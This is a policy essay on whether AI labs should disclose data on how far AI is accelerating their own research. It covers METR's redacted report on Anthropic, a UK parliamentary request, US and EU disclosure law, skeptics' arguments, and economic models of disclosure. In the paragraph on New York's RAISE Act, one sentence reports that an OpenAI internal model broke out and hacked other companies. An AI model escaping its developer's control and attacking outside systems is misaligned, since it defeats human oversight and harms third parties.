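Labs have options between publishing everything and publishing a single number. They can delay publication, round or aggregate the data, or show different people different amounts of it, though each method has its own drawback.

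Delaying publication makes sense for information that soon loses its commercial value, such as the score of a model about to go on sale. But delay does more harm when progress is fast. If a lab's pace has doubled, a six-month delay hides as much progress as a twelve-month delay did before. METR judged that Anthropic's models of July 15 had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but that judgment did not appear until November 5, sixteen weeks later. A lab can train and deploy another model in that time, so any delay needs a fixed limit, and some findings should probably be published without delay.

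Rounding a pace figure protects very little, because the figure contains little that needs protecting, and it can mislead readers. METR calculated from the private risk report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. "Less than two" is true of 1.97, but it would also be true of 1.1, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. If labs round, they should round to the nearest convenient figure and give a range, instead of reporting only whether the figure is above or below a threshold.

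An aggregate score hides which tasks a model has become good at, which is what a competitor would most like to know. But it also hides the choices that went into the total. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty was distributed, its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration on a composite score ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. A reader who has only the composite can't tell which assumption is best. A lab that publishes an aggregate should therefore let someone outside the company see the underlying scores.

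The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading labs, already has a scheme for releasing information in tiers. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* covers tests of whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Labs would generally publish the research question, an outline of the methods, the main findings and the limitations. They would share detailed methods and fully specified threats only within trusted networks, and keep the most sensitive material private. The tier can depend on the result, so a lab might normally publish its main finding but withhold it if it confirms a specific new biological threat.

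Labs couldn't simply copy this scheme for data on acceleration, because other labs are the ones they want to keep it from. With biological weapons, the aim is to keep information from terrorists and hostile states, so another lab's safety team is a natural member of a trusted network. For acceleration data, the middle tier would have to consist of people who understand frontier research but don't work for a competitor, and few people qualify. The tier would also need rules about when its members could take a job at a competing lab.

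METR's proposals, spread over several documents, amount to a tiered system of disclosure to the public, the government and evaluators. In a January 2025 post, METR asked labs to tell the public how they decide whether to scale up, what dangerous capabilities they find and how they reduce the risks, including for models they haven't released. It also asked for much stronger protection for whistleblowers, to give the public some assurance that labs follow their own policies. In a March 2025 comment on the US AI Action Plan, METR recommended that government officials measure the automation of research inside labs and require labs to report large training runs. Evaluators like METR get the deepest access. They publish their conclusions and say whether these depend on anything the lab removed.

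*The need for transparency in frontier AI*, Anthropic's own proposal, covers less of the data relevant to acceleration. It would have developers publish a framework for assessing and reducing unreasonable risks, "subject to reasonable redaction protections for sensitive information". Such a framework describes how a lab intends to handle danger, and a company could publish a very good one without disclosing how fast its models are improving.

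Every tier below the public one also adds places where secrets can leak. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two notable security incidents from that year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers systematically probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and increased its spending on security.

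METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about a nonpublic model, and they refer to it by a codename. Evaluators with employee-like access can study much of the evidence inside the lab, which reduces the need to keep copies elsewhere. Even with these precautions, an organization that works with several competing labs is an obvious target for anyone who wants the labs' secrets, and a government office that collected the same data from all of them would be a bigger target.

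## The view that governments should obtain the data

Many people accept that a lab's competitors shouldn't see its research data, but they don't think the lab should decide which public officials may see it. A company that warns of catastrophe is asking legislators to act, and Anthropic's chief executive has asked them to create a power to block training runs. Legislators who can't examine the evidence have to rely on what the company or METR tells them.

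This argument holds even if Anthropic's managers weigh the harms of disclosure as honestly as they can. The company bears much of the harm if a trade secret leaks, but only a small part of it if a parliament legislates badly for lack of information, so it will probably redact more than the public would want. Governments have handled the same conflict in other industries. Drug regulators read unpublished trial data and manufacturing methods, and bank supervisors read loan books that banks would never show one another.

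### The subpoena proposal and the British request

Kelsey Piper made the American version of the proposal in "Subpoena Anthropic", published in the online magazine The Argument. Mowshowitz endorsed it and thinks Congress should want to see METR's full report "along with everything else Anthropic and Dario Amodei know". The unredacted report would give Congress METR's interpretation of the data, and the other information would let Congress check that interpretation and ask about things METR didn't investigate.

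A subpoena is an order to produce documents or to testify, with penalties for refusal. A congressional committee can issue one when it is investigating a subject on which Congress could legislate, as it clearly could on AI development. Committees don't generally accept trade secrecy as a reason to refuse, although they often negotiate over who may read the documents and where. If a company still refuses, the committee can seek a prosecution for contempt or go to court. Either can take a year or more, and by then the lab may have replaced the models that the data describes. A subpoena is probably most useful as a threat that gets a company to negotiate.

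It also covers only existing evidence, so Congress couldn't obtain a careful study of AI's contribution if nobody at Anthropic had done one.

In Britain, a parliamentary committee has asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of a METR safety report. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had invited four AI companies to a session on AI security in October (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026). Its suggested questions included whether safety testing before release should be compulsory, and whether companies would accept mandatory reporting of serious incidents, such as signs that human control was failing. On November 27 the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland. Byrne wanted either the complete report by December 4 or an explanation of each redaction (Faisal, *UK Parliament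 Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*, 2026).

Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, repeated the company's argument that the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could help competitors. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess". If Faisal's account of the request is right, Byrne had asked for the reason behind each redaction, but Anthropic gave the same general reason for all of them.

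The same letter mentions Amodei's five principles for AI safety legislation, one of which is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A government can't enforce that limit without measuring how fast self-improvement is happening, and Anthropic was declining to give a legislature that kind of measurement. Amodei's outline would at least put outside evaluators inside the labs, but the government would still need their findings in enough detail to defend a decision to stop a training run.

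Byrne (2026) replied within hours and narrowed the request, setting a new deadline of December 11. Byrne wrote that commercial sensitivity might justify withholding the material from publication, but "does not preclude its confidential disclosure to a parliamentary committee". White's stated reason doesn't answer this narrower request very well, because members of Parliament don't train models. Anthropic could still reply that a committee might leak the report, that giving it to one legislature would make it hard to refuse the next, and that every copy adds to the risk.

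A Commons committee can order a company to produce documents, but it can do little to a foreign company that refuses. It has more power over people in the country. In 2018 another Commons committee obtained internal Facebook documents by ordering the head of a small American software company, who had them on a visit to London, to hand them over. Byrne's committee could summon senior staff from Anthropic's British office, but they may not have the unredacted report.

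The British government has a more cooperative channel to the labs, the UK's AI Security Institute. In the UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), Chris Elmore answered for the Foreign Office on December 3 when asked about Anthropic's pause and American proposals for a power to halt AI development. He said the institute has strong relationships with the labs and tests the most capable models before deployment. But tests of a finished model don't show how much of the development work AI did. The institute's staff would be well placed to interpret data on acceleration, but they depend on the labs' cooperation, and the committee demanding the data has no comparable technical staff.

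### What the Institute for Progress proposes

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has published the most detailed list of what a government might want to know. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) examined the July open letter by lab employees and made 23 recommendations. They found good evidence that labs are automating more of their research, but limited evidence that this was already speeding up AI progress in general. Anthropic's benchmarking suggested that its Mythos models had started a new, steeper trend, but independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August.

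Fist and colleagues interpret "pacing" as a conditional rule. The government and the labs would agree in advance which kinds of automated research are dangerous, and at what level. If a lab crossed one of these thresholds, it would have a reason to move staff and compute out of that research and into safety work or spreading existing AI. The plan depends on disclosure, because someone outside the lab must be able to tell when it has crossed a threshold.

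Because so much is uncertain, they look for policies that governments are unlikely to regret. They have five criteria. A policy should

1. target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
2. slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
3. cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research never becomes dangerous;
4. not systematically disadvantage more cautious labs and countries;
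5. not create a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused.

Confidential reporting of research data does well on the first three criteria. It can be limited to a handful of labs, it doesn't delay any product, and better knowledge of AI progress is useful to a government whatever happens. Piper's proposal does less well on the fourth, at least if Congress were to subpoena Anthropic alone. Anthropic let METR study its research for eleven weeks, and a lab that had refused would have no such report to hand over. If cooperating with evaluators leads to a subpoena, lawyers at the other labs will probably advise against it. Requiring every frontier lab to report at the same time avoids this problem and lets officials compare the answers.

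The Institute for Progress sorts useful information into five categories: general AI capabilities and the science behind them, models' ability to do AI research, how far each company has automated its research, how it manages the risks, and the documents that set out how its models should behave. The third category contains most of what an official would need to assess a claim of acceleration. It includes changes in research staff and in the use of AI, how often people review or correct delegated tasks, and the gap between internal and public models. It also includes the rate at which a company's models improve, broken down by cause in units of effective compute. An analyst could use these figures to attempt an independent estimate of how much AI contributed to the improvement.

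Fist and colleagues think the risk to commercial secrets is manageable. They argue that most frontier labs in the United States and China probably know the general technical facts already, and that the public interest in company-level data outweighs the remaining risk, except for some details of cutting-edge breakthroughs. They also point out that openness used to be normal. In 2020, OpenAI published details of how it built GPT-3, and in 2022, Google published detailed scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its compute and data.

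They don't want the law to compel any of this, though they think it should require labs to disclose how they manage risk, report incidents, protect whistleblowers and publish their models' behavior specifications. For everything in the first three categories, they rely on employees to press their managers and on industry bodies to restore the old norm. That seems optimistic, because by their own account labs disclose most of this information "in a limited way or not at all". They also say the old norm weakened as the research became more valuable, and its value is still rising. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes quarterly reports to the federal government, which would get the data more reliably.

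### What existing law requires

Current rules mostly concern how a lab manages catastrophic risk, and barely cover how fast its research is moving. A lab could comply with all of them without giving any government the data behind METR's estimate.

| Rule | Does it cover data on research acceleration? | Who receives the information? | When does it apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Only if it appears in a lab's own assessment of catastrophic risk | The public gets the lab's safety framework; a state office gets summaries of risks from internal use | Since January 2026; summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
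| New York's RAISE Act | No specific requirement | The public gets the framework; the state gets incident reports | From January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Partly, through forecasts of when models will reach higher levels of risk | The European Commission's AI Office; the public may get a summary | Underlying duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
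| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Only if it appears in a risk assessment | The Department of Commerce, confidentially | Introduced in July 2026 |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (federal bill) | Yes, for some internal models that can accelerate AI research | The federal government | Introduced in June 2026 |

The SB 53 rule closest to this subject covers internal deployment. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. If Anthropic's assessment discussed how far AI was accelerating its research, the summary might mention it. But the law requires only a summary, not the data, and these summaries are exempt from public-records requests.

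SB 53 also has a sensible rule on redactions. In the documents it must publish under the law, a developer may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe and justify each redaction, as far as it can without giving the secret away, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Byrne's first letter seems to have asked for much the same thing. SB 53 didn't require METR's assessment, so Anthropic didn't have to follow this rule in November. Extending the rule to any outside assessment that a lab cites in support of a public warning would be a small legal change and would burden the lab very little.

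SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. It isn't clear how much this helps with claims about speed. Anthropic said in its public risk report that its speed-up from AI was "not yet" a factor of two, when its private estimate was just below two. California's attorney general would find it difficult, it seems, to bring a case over a statement like that, which would require showing that a claim about research speed was also a claim about catastrophic risk and that a literally true sentence was materially misleading. The rule is better suited to a lab that conceals a known danger than to one that reports a number imprecisely.

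New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. Both laws require safety frameworks that cover internally deployed models, but according to the Institute for Progress, neither requires any disclosure specific to automated research. The institute adds that neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose that its internal model had broken out and hacked other companies. Laws that don't cover such an incident are unlikely to cover a gradual change in the pace of progress.

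The European Code is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed. When signatories identify a model's risks, they have to consider whether it can automate AI research. They also have to estimate when they will build a model that exceeds the highest level of risk any of their models has reached, and justify the estimate. A lab that believed its pace of progress had doubled would presumably have to bring those dates forward, so the AI Office could learn of an acceleration from a change in the forecasts. The office gets the unredacted framework, while the public may get only a summary. However, the main report on each model is not due until the company puts that model on the European market, so a model that stays inside the lab could escape that requirement for a long time.

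The United States has no comparable federal law. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government can get access to top models up to 30 days before release. Fist and colleagues mention the framework as a way to find and patch software flaws before attackers get the same capabilities. That is a good use for early access, but officials learn little about acceleration from it. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't easily find out whether officials ask for anything more.

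Two federal bills would go further. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish how they decide to deploy a model internally, send the Department of Commerce periodic confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act covers models that have "demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research without being prompted to. It is the only one of the five rules in the table that makes the ability to speed up research reportable in itself. Officials would usefully learn that a lab had such a model, but not necessarily how much the model had sped up the lab's research. A third bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would strengthen protections for employees who report dangers to the public. Staff who know what a lab has redacted could then tell the government with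 less fear of losing their jobs.

Anthropic has also drafted legislation, and the text leaked in October. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said it had turned its existing policy proposals into a bill for a few interested congressional offices. Some of its ideas, including those in Amodei's essay on pacing, were too new to put into legislative language. Mowshowitz (2026) thought the terms were bad and that the company should not have offered them as a starting point (*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Legislators asked Anthropic for a draft partly because few people outside the labs know the subject well enough to write one, and keeping the evidence inside the labs makes legislators more dependent on them.

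### Claims in a stock-market prospectus

Securities law already punishes a lab for misleading statements about its business. *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) reports that Anthropic filed a prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26. A prospectus describes a company to people who might buy its shares, and is part of a registration statement. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the registration statement, when it took effect, contained a material falsehood or left out a material fact needed to keep it from misleading them. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. The directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable, unless they show that they investigated with reasonable care.

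A statement in the prospectus deserves more trust than the same one in a blog post. Lawyers have probably asked for the evidence behind every figure, including the productivity figures, and an invented number could be extremely expensive. A company also can't protect itself by calling a claim a forecast, because the legal safe harbor for forward-looking statements doesn't apply to an initial public offering.

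The claims still aren't audited as research findings. Accountants audit the financial statements, not how much of the code Claude wrote or whether its output made the next model arrive sooner. The commission's staff check whether the disclosure looks complete and may ask for changes, but they don't rerun experiments. Anthropic satisfies the law if it counts the lines of code correctly, even if that count is a poor measure of the pace of progress. A sincere opinion, such as a belief that AI is speeding up research, doesn't become a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong, though it can mislead if the company hides facts that undercut it.

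Securities law also treats boasts and warnings differently. A company can get into legal trouble for exaggerating its productivity or failing to mention a danger, but nobody sues because it listed a danger that never materialized. A warning about catastrophe in Anthropic's nearly 100 pages of risk factors is therefore weak evidence that the company thinks catastrophe is likely. A specific claim about productivity is somewhat stronger evidence of what the company believes, because its lawyers had a reason to tone the claim down.

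The remedy is also meant for investors, who can recover money if the share price falls. Someone harmed by an AI accident gets nothing from this law. A lawsuit might eventually make internal documents public, but probably years too late to inform a decision about the next training run.

### Objections

Some people doubt that governments could understand the data. Congress closed its own technology think tank, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995 under Newt Gingrich. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) argues for rebuilding it. Without technical advisers, a committee that received METR's full report might do worse than one with only the summary. Much of the redacted evidence is ambiguous, so members could pick whichever figures supported the view they already held about a pause.

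The Institute for Progress agrees that the government lacks the necessary institutions, and wants Congress to strengthen the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It proposes giving CAISI at least $84 million a year, a direct line to a senior official, and 184 staff, some of whom would work inside the labs. Expanding CAISI would take time, but lack of expertise is a poor reason to wait for the data. Staff learn to interpret data by working with it, and good analysts have little reason to join an office that has none to analyze. In the meantime, a committee could ask METR's researchers to explain the full report in a closed session, if Anthropic released them from confidentiality.

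Leaks are a more serious problem. The Commons committee that obtained Facebook's documents in 2018 published many of them within weeks, although a California court had sealed them. Parliamentary privilege protected the committee from legal consequences. Members of Congress have similar protection for what they disclose in committee or on the floor. A legislature's promise of confidentiality therefore depends heavily on its members' restraint.

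A government can reduce the risk by asking for growth rates instead of budgets. Officials could read the most sensitive documents, such as the analyses of bottlenecks, at the lab and take no copies. This is slower and less convenient than emailing them, and officials could still reveal what they remember, but labs already take that risk with every employee who might leave for a rival.

Political misuse is harder to prevent by design, and Anthropic has recently been in conflict with its own government. In June the Trump administration forced the company to take its two newest models offline. Techdirt's *Apparently The Real Reason Anthropic’s Models Are Offline* (2026) attributes this to an old personal grudge of the president's. Techdirt is openly hostile to the decision, so its account of the motive should be read with some caution. In a separate dispute, the government had designated Anthropic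 a supply chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make* (Özden, 2026) describes the company's lawsuit alleging retaliation "for speaking on issues of AI safety and responsible AI use". Anthropic later won relief from one of the two designations, and its challenge to the other was still before an appeals court in late August.

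An administration with a grievance against a lab could leak an embarrassing figure from its confidential research data, or use evidence of acceleration as a pretext for restricting that company while leaving its rivals alone. Fear of this might also lead labs to stop giving warnings. These risks make the fifth of the Institute for Progress's criteria especially important for disclosure. Requiring the same data from every lab would make selective treatment easier to detect. It would also help to send the data to an office that has no say over government contracts, and to let legislators from both parties see it. These safeguards would make abuse harder, but they wouldn't stop a president who was willing to ignore them. The choice of recipient matters more in a country where the executive has already punished the company.

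The last objection comes from people who want the evidence published. California's summaries are exempt from disclosure, reports under the FRONTIER Act would be confidential, and the administration won't discuss its own framework. If officials read the data and announce that everything is fine, the public can check that claim no better than when Anthropic or METR made it. Voters can remove officials, unlike a company's managers, but they can hardly judge how officials handled evidence the public hasn't seen.

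A government office with the right to obtain labs' data could also have a duty to publish. If it received every lab's data, it could release industry averages, state its own conclusions about each lab, and say which conclusions depended on secret evidence, much as METR did in November. Byrne's committee would need something like this if Anthropic gave it the report in confidence. The committee could question ministers far more effectively, but when it recommended a law, it would have to ask hundreds of other members of Parliament to trust a document they couldn't read.

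## The view that warnings without data should be discounted

In early December, Byrne's committee was still waiting for METR's full report, and the public had no prospect of seeing it. For now, readers have to judge the warning without it. Skeptics think the warning deserves little weight until the labs produce their data, though they give quite different reasons.

### The skeptics' case

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), published in Tech Policy Press twelve days after METR's assessment, argues that Anthropic's numbers measure a narrow kind of progress, but doesn't accuse the company of inventing them. A benchmark can only include problems that fit on a test, usually ones whose answers a computer can mark right or wrong. Labs also train their models on problems of this kind. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes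 the model more likely to produce the kind of text that led to correct answers. Coding ability improves quickly because code is easy to check. Salvaggio accepts that these gains are real, but doubts that they extend to the other abilities a model would need to improve itself.

The main evidence is an experiment from the summer of 2026. Researchers took questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Without seeing the papers, AI agents had to design an experiment to answer each question, run it and evaluate the results. Human researchers then graded the work. The agents could build the software for an experiment, but they didn't respond to feedback and carried on with approaches that had obviously failed. Salvaggio adds that copies of one model tend to converge on the same ideas because they share the same training.

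This is a good argument against predictions like that of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who wrote after METR's report that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of months. It is weaker against the claim that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before, because that improvement doesn't require AI to do research alone. A lab could still speed up a great deal if people chose the questions and agents did the engineering. METR also limited its main estimate to well-specified tasks, so METR and Salvaggio disagree less than the article's tone suggests.

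Other critics focus on who produced the figures and when. In June, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* pointed out that all the figures in *When AI builds itself* were "self-reported and unaudited" and appeared days after Anthropic filed to go public. It also noted that Anthropic had said in April that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of severe software vulnerabilities, and that people later questioned how much of this claim rested on a small sample checked by hand. When Salvaggio wrote, Anthropic was due to go public that week at a target valuation of $1.4 trillion. A company about to go public gains if investors believe its products are improving at record speed.

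David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council and former White House AI czar, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). Regulatory capture usually means that an industry has come to control the agency that regulates it, but Sacks uses the phrase for a company that frightens the government into adopting rules that suit the company. He was still making the charge in August 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

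Such rules would suit a large lab because much of the cost of complying is fixed. A $5 million audit hardly matters to a company with billions in revenue, but it could bankrupt a startup with twenty employees. Sacks used this argument against Amodei's November plan. He wrote that big labs could absorb the costs but that the plan would not work for "the long tail of small custom models" that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026).

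Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, answered an earlier version of the charge by saying that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could benefit the whole industry, according to The Decoder. A duty to report research data could apply only to companies that spend more than a certain amount on compute, which would exempt small custom models. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially ones that anyone can download and modify. There will therefore be pressure to lower any threshold, so the charge has some basis.

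Some critics who want regulation share the suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on an approval system, and told the labs in September that they could slow down without asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Under product liability, companies pay for the harm their products do, so nobody has to judge their warnings in advance. Liability works for ordinary harms, but a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it is worth.

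### Accuracy, motive and the burden of proof

These critics make three claims that are easy to confuse: the figures are wrong, the labs' motive is suspect, and the public has no duty to act on what it can't check.

There is little evidence that the figures are wrong. In June, nobody outside Anthropic had checked them, but METR has since used internal data to support part of the case for acceleration. The clearest distortion METR found was that the public version of the August risk report understated the speed-up, which goes against the idea that Anthropic exaggerates. METR's support is limited because Anthropic supplied the data, and because METR, according to Salvaggio, has close ties to the industry it monitors.

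The skeptics' argument about motive is stronger. A lab's motive to report faster progress doesn't make the report false, but it does affect how far to trust a report that nobody else can verify. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a lab has or hasn't doubled its pace. A lab with nothing to gain might announce a doubling 90% of the time if it had happened and 10% of the time if it hadn't, so after an announcement the reader should be 90% confident that it had. A lab about to sell shares might make the same announcement 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it weren't, so the reader should be only 60% confident. Discounting the second lab's announcement is therefore reasonable, but its motive is not evidence that its progress hasn't accelerated.

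The share sale is also weaker evidence of insincerity than it looks. Anthropic filed its first papers around the beginning of June and was due to list in mid-November, so any warning in those five and a half months would have come shortly before a share sale. Selling shares also doesn't explain everything the company has said. Investors may like to hear that a product is powerful, but they have less reason to welcome a delayed training run or a government veto over future ones. Securities law also makes it risky to exaggerate a product's power in a prospectus.

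Most people who have looked for signs that the warnings are sincere have found some. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, concluded that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking" their concern. The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, saw "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in the June essay. Sacks has conceded that Anthropic's motives might be ideological instead of commercial, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a partisan site that agrees with much of the criticism. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI now consider the strongest internal models too dangerous to release. People who sincerely believe the warnings may still be mistaken. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes several researchers who expect recursive self-improvement to take longer than Anthropic does,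 one of whom pointed to shortages of data and compute.

On November 30, within hours of one another, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for some kind of limit or human control. VandeHei and Allen think "maybe we should believe" the companies, because businesses normally fight limits on what they can do. Rivals don't usually agree on this, but their statements aren't independent evidence, because the companies share the same incentives. All three gain if people think their technology is extraordinarily powerful, and all three could afford to comply with rules that a smaller competitor couldn't.

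The claim about the public's duty is the hardest to answer. Someone who asks for the power to block training runs should normally have to give evidence that it is needed. The usual reply is that waiting for complete evidence is also risky, because if the warning is right, safeguards that arrive a year late may come after some irreversible harm. But on its own, this reply would justify almost any demand, provided the predicted disaster was bad enough.

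The public should want more evidence for a warning when the lab is asking for a more costly response. Suppose that acting on a correct warning would prevent $20 million in harm. An action that costs $1 million is worth taking if the warning has more than a 5% chance of being right, while one that costs $10 million needs more than a 50% chance. Requiring labs to report how fast their compute and staff are growing is cheap, so a skeptic could support it even if they thought the warning was probably exaggerated. Stopping a training run is expensive and easier to abuse, so the same person could reasonably withhold support until there is more evidence. The skeptics' best argument therefore supports demanding the data rather than ignoring the subject.

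### When silence is revealing

Skeptics can also ask why a lab with convincing data would hide it, and suspect that a lab that publishes no data has none that is convincing. Economists have studied a version of this question since around 1980, and under some conditions the suspicion is correct.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of closed boxes that each hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and can't lie about it, but can say nothing or be vague. If the seller says a box holds at least six, buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, buyers conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with even one apple would have said so. Buyers assume the worst that is consistent with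 what the seller tells them, so the seller does best by telling them everything. Economists call this unraveling, and it happens even without competing sellers.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result with a salesman who can hide any of his data about a product but can't misreport it. If buyers can tell when something is missing, their best policy is "extreme skepticism", which means treating whatever is missing as unfavorable. The salesman responds by disclosing everything. But if buyers can only take in a few pieces of data, he shows them the most favorable ones, and they should assume that the rest are no better than the worst they have seen. Likewise, if a lab publishes three impressive measurements out of thirty, readers should assume that the other 27 are no more impressive than the weakest of the three.

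Both results depend on the strong assumptions that disclosure costs almost nothing and that buyers can check what is disclosed. Grossman's example of a statement buyers can't check is a doctor saying "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world". A lab that says it is moving twice as fast, but gives no baseline or method, is making a similar claim. Milgrom's model also assumes that buyers know what data the salesman has. Outsiders usually don't know what data a lab has, so they can't tell a lab that has never measured AI's contribution from one that is hiding the result. METR helped by disclosing that Anthropic had removed evidence, so readers at least know that something important is missing.

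Grossman also considers what a seller can do if buyers can't check quality at all. The seller can offer a warranty, which is more expensive to honor if the product is bad. Similarly, a lab that can't show its evidence could make a commitment that would be foolish if it didn't believe its own warning. Anthropic's decision to delay a training run is a weak example of this, because outsiders don't know how much the delay costs.

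Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model explains why companies stay silent even when they have good news. In the model, a manager has information about an asset's value and decides whether to release it based on how the market price would respond. Zhu's university slides, *Verrecchia (1983)*, trace the main result to the cost of disclosure. The manager releases information only if it is better than some threshold, because below that the gain in price doesn't cover the cost. Investors can't tell whether a silent company has bad news or only moderately good news. Disclosure might be costly because it helps competitors, which is the reason Anthropic gives for its redactions. Zhu notes that this cost may fall over time, and the threshold falls with it. If a lab is still hiding a figure a year after its competitors have caught up, competition is a much weaker excuse.

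Some companies seem to face such costs, but many don't. Liu-Watts describes a way to estimate them from the earnings forecasts that managers choose to publish. About two in ten of the companies that made at least one forecast had a positive cost, and for the median company in that group it was about 2% of assets. That is substantial, but the small share of companies with a positive cost is a reason not to accept every appeal to commercial sensitivity.

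### A worked example

The following numbers are invented to illustrate how the models work. Suppose a lab's pace of progress is 1, 1.5, 2 or 3 times what it used to be, with each equally likely. Only the lab knows its pace. It can't lie, and it wants readers to believe its pace is as high as possible. Its payoff is the pace they believe it has, minus the cost of disclosing.

If disclosing does a lab no harm in itself, readers who hear nothing might first guess the average of the four paces (1, 1.5, 2 and 3), which is 1.875. A lab at 2 or 3 does better by disclosing, because its pace is above that guess. Once readers expect this, they take silence to mean a pace of 1 or 1.5, which average 1.25, so a lab at 1.5 discloses too. Only the lab at 1 has no reason to disclose.

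Suppose that disclosing lowers a lab's payoff by 0.6. A lab at 3 gets 3 − 0.6 = 2.4 by disclosing, which is more than the 1.875 it would get if all four labs stayed silent. A lab at 2 would get 1.4 by disclosing, which is less than the silent labs' average of (1 + 1.5 + 2)/3 = 1.5, so it stays silent, as do the two slower labs. A reader who assumed that silence meant no acceleration would be wrong about two of the three silent labs, including one that had doubled its pace.

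The same cost also allows a different outcome. If readers are harsher from the start and take silence to mean 1.25, a lab at 2 gains by disclosing, since it still has 1.4 after the cost. Only the labs at 1 and 1.5 then stay silent, and their average is 1.25, so the readers were right. This partly supports the skeptics, because harsher readers can get more disclosure out of a lab without any change in the law.

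But labs probably don't all lose the same amount by disclosing, because the fastest lab's methods are worth the most to its competitors. If a lab at 3 loses three times as much, or 1.8, it would be left with 1.2 and would stay silent too. Then no lab discloses, and readers can't learn anything from silence. In that case the lab with the most alarming data also has the strongest reason to hide it.

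### Why a real lab is harder to read

Unlike Grossman's seller, who always wants buyers to think there are more apples, a lab doesn't always want to appear faster. A fast pace may impress investors and potential recruits, but regulators may respond with restrictions, and the lab's own policy may call for expensive precautions. Anthropic had reason to look slow in the August risk report, because a finding that it had passed its early-warning threshold would have had consequences. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had passed the threshold. Weeks later, Amodei was using the speed of progress to argue for a slowdown.

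If a lab wants to look slow, its silence suggests a fast pace instead of a slow one. If disclosure is free, all the slower labs publish, so silence means that the pace is 3. The table shows what silence implies if readers first guess 1.875 and then revise the guess as they work out which labs would disclose. In the last two rows, readers think the lab is equally likely to want to look fast or slow.

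| What the lab wants | Cost of disclosure | Labs that stay silent | Average pace that silence implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| To look fast | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| To look fast | 0.6 | 1, 1.5 and 2 | 1.5 |
| To look slow | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| To look slow | 0.6 | 2 and 3 | 2.5 |
| Readers can't tell | 0 | 1 and 1.5 if it wants to look fast; 2 and 3 if it wants to look slow | 1.875 |
| Readers can't tell | 0.6 | 1, 1.5 and 2 if it wants to look fast; 1.5, 2 and 3 if it wants to look slow | 1.83 |

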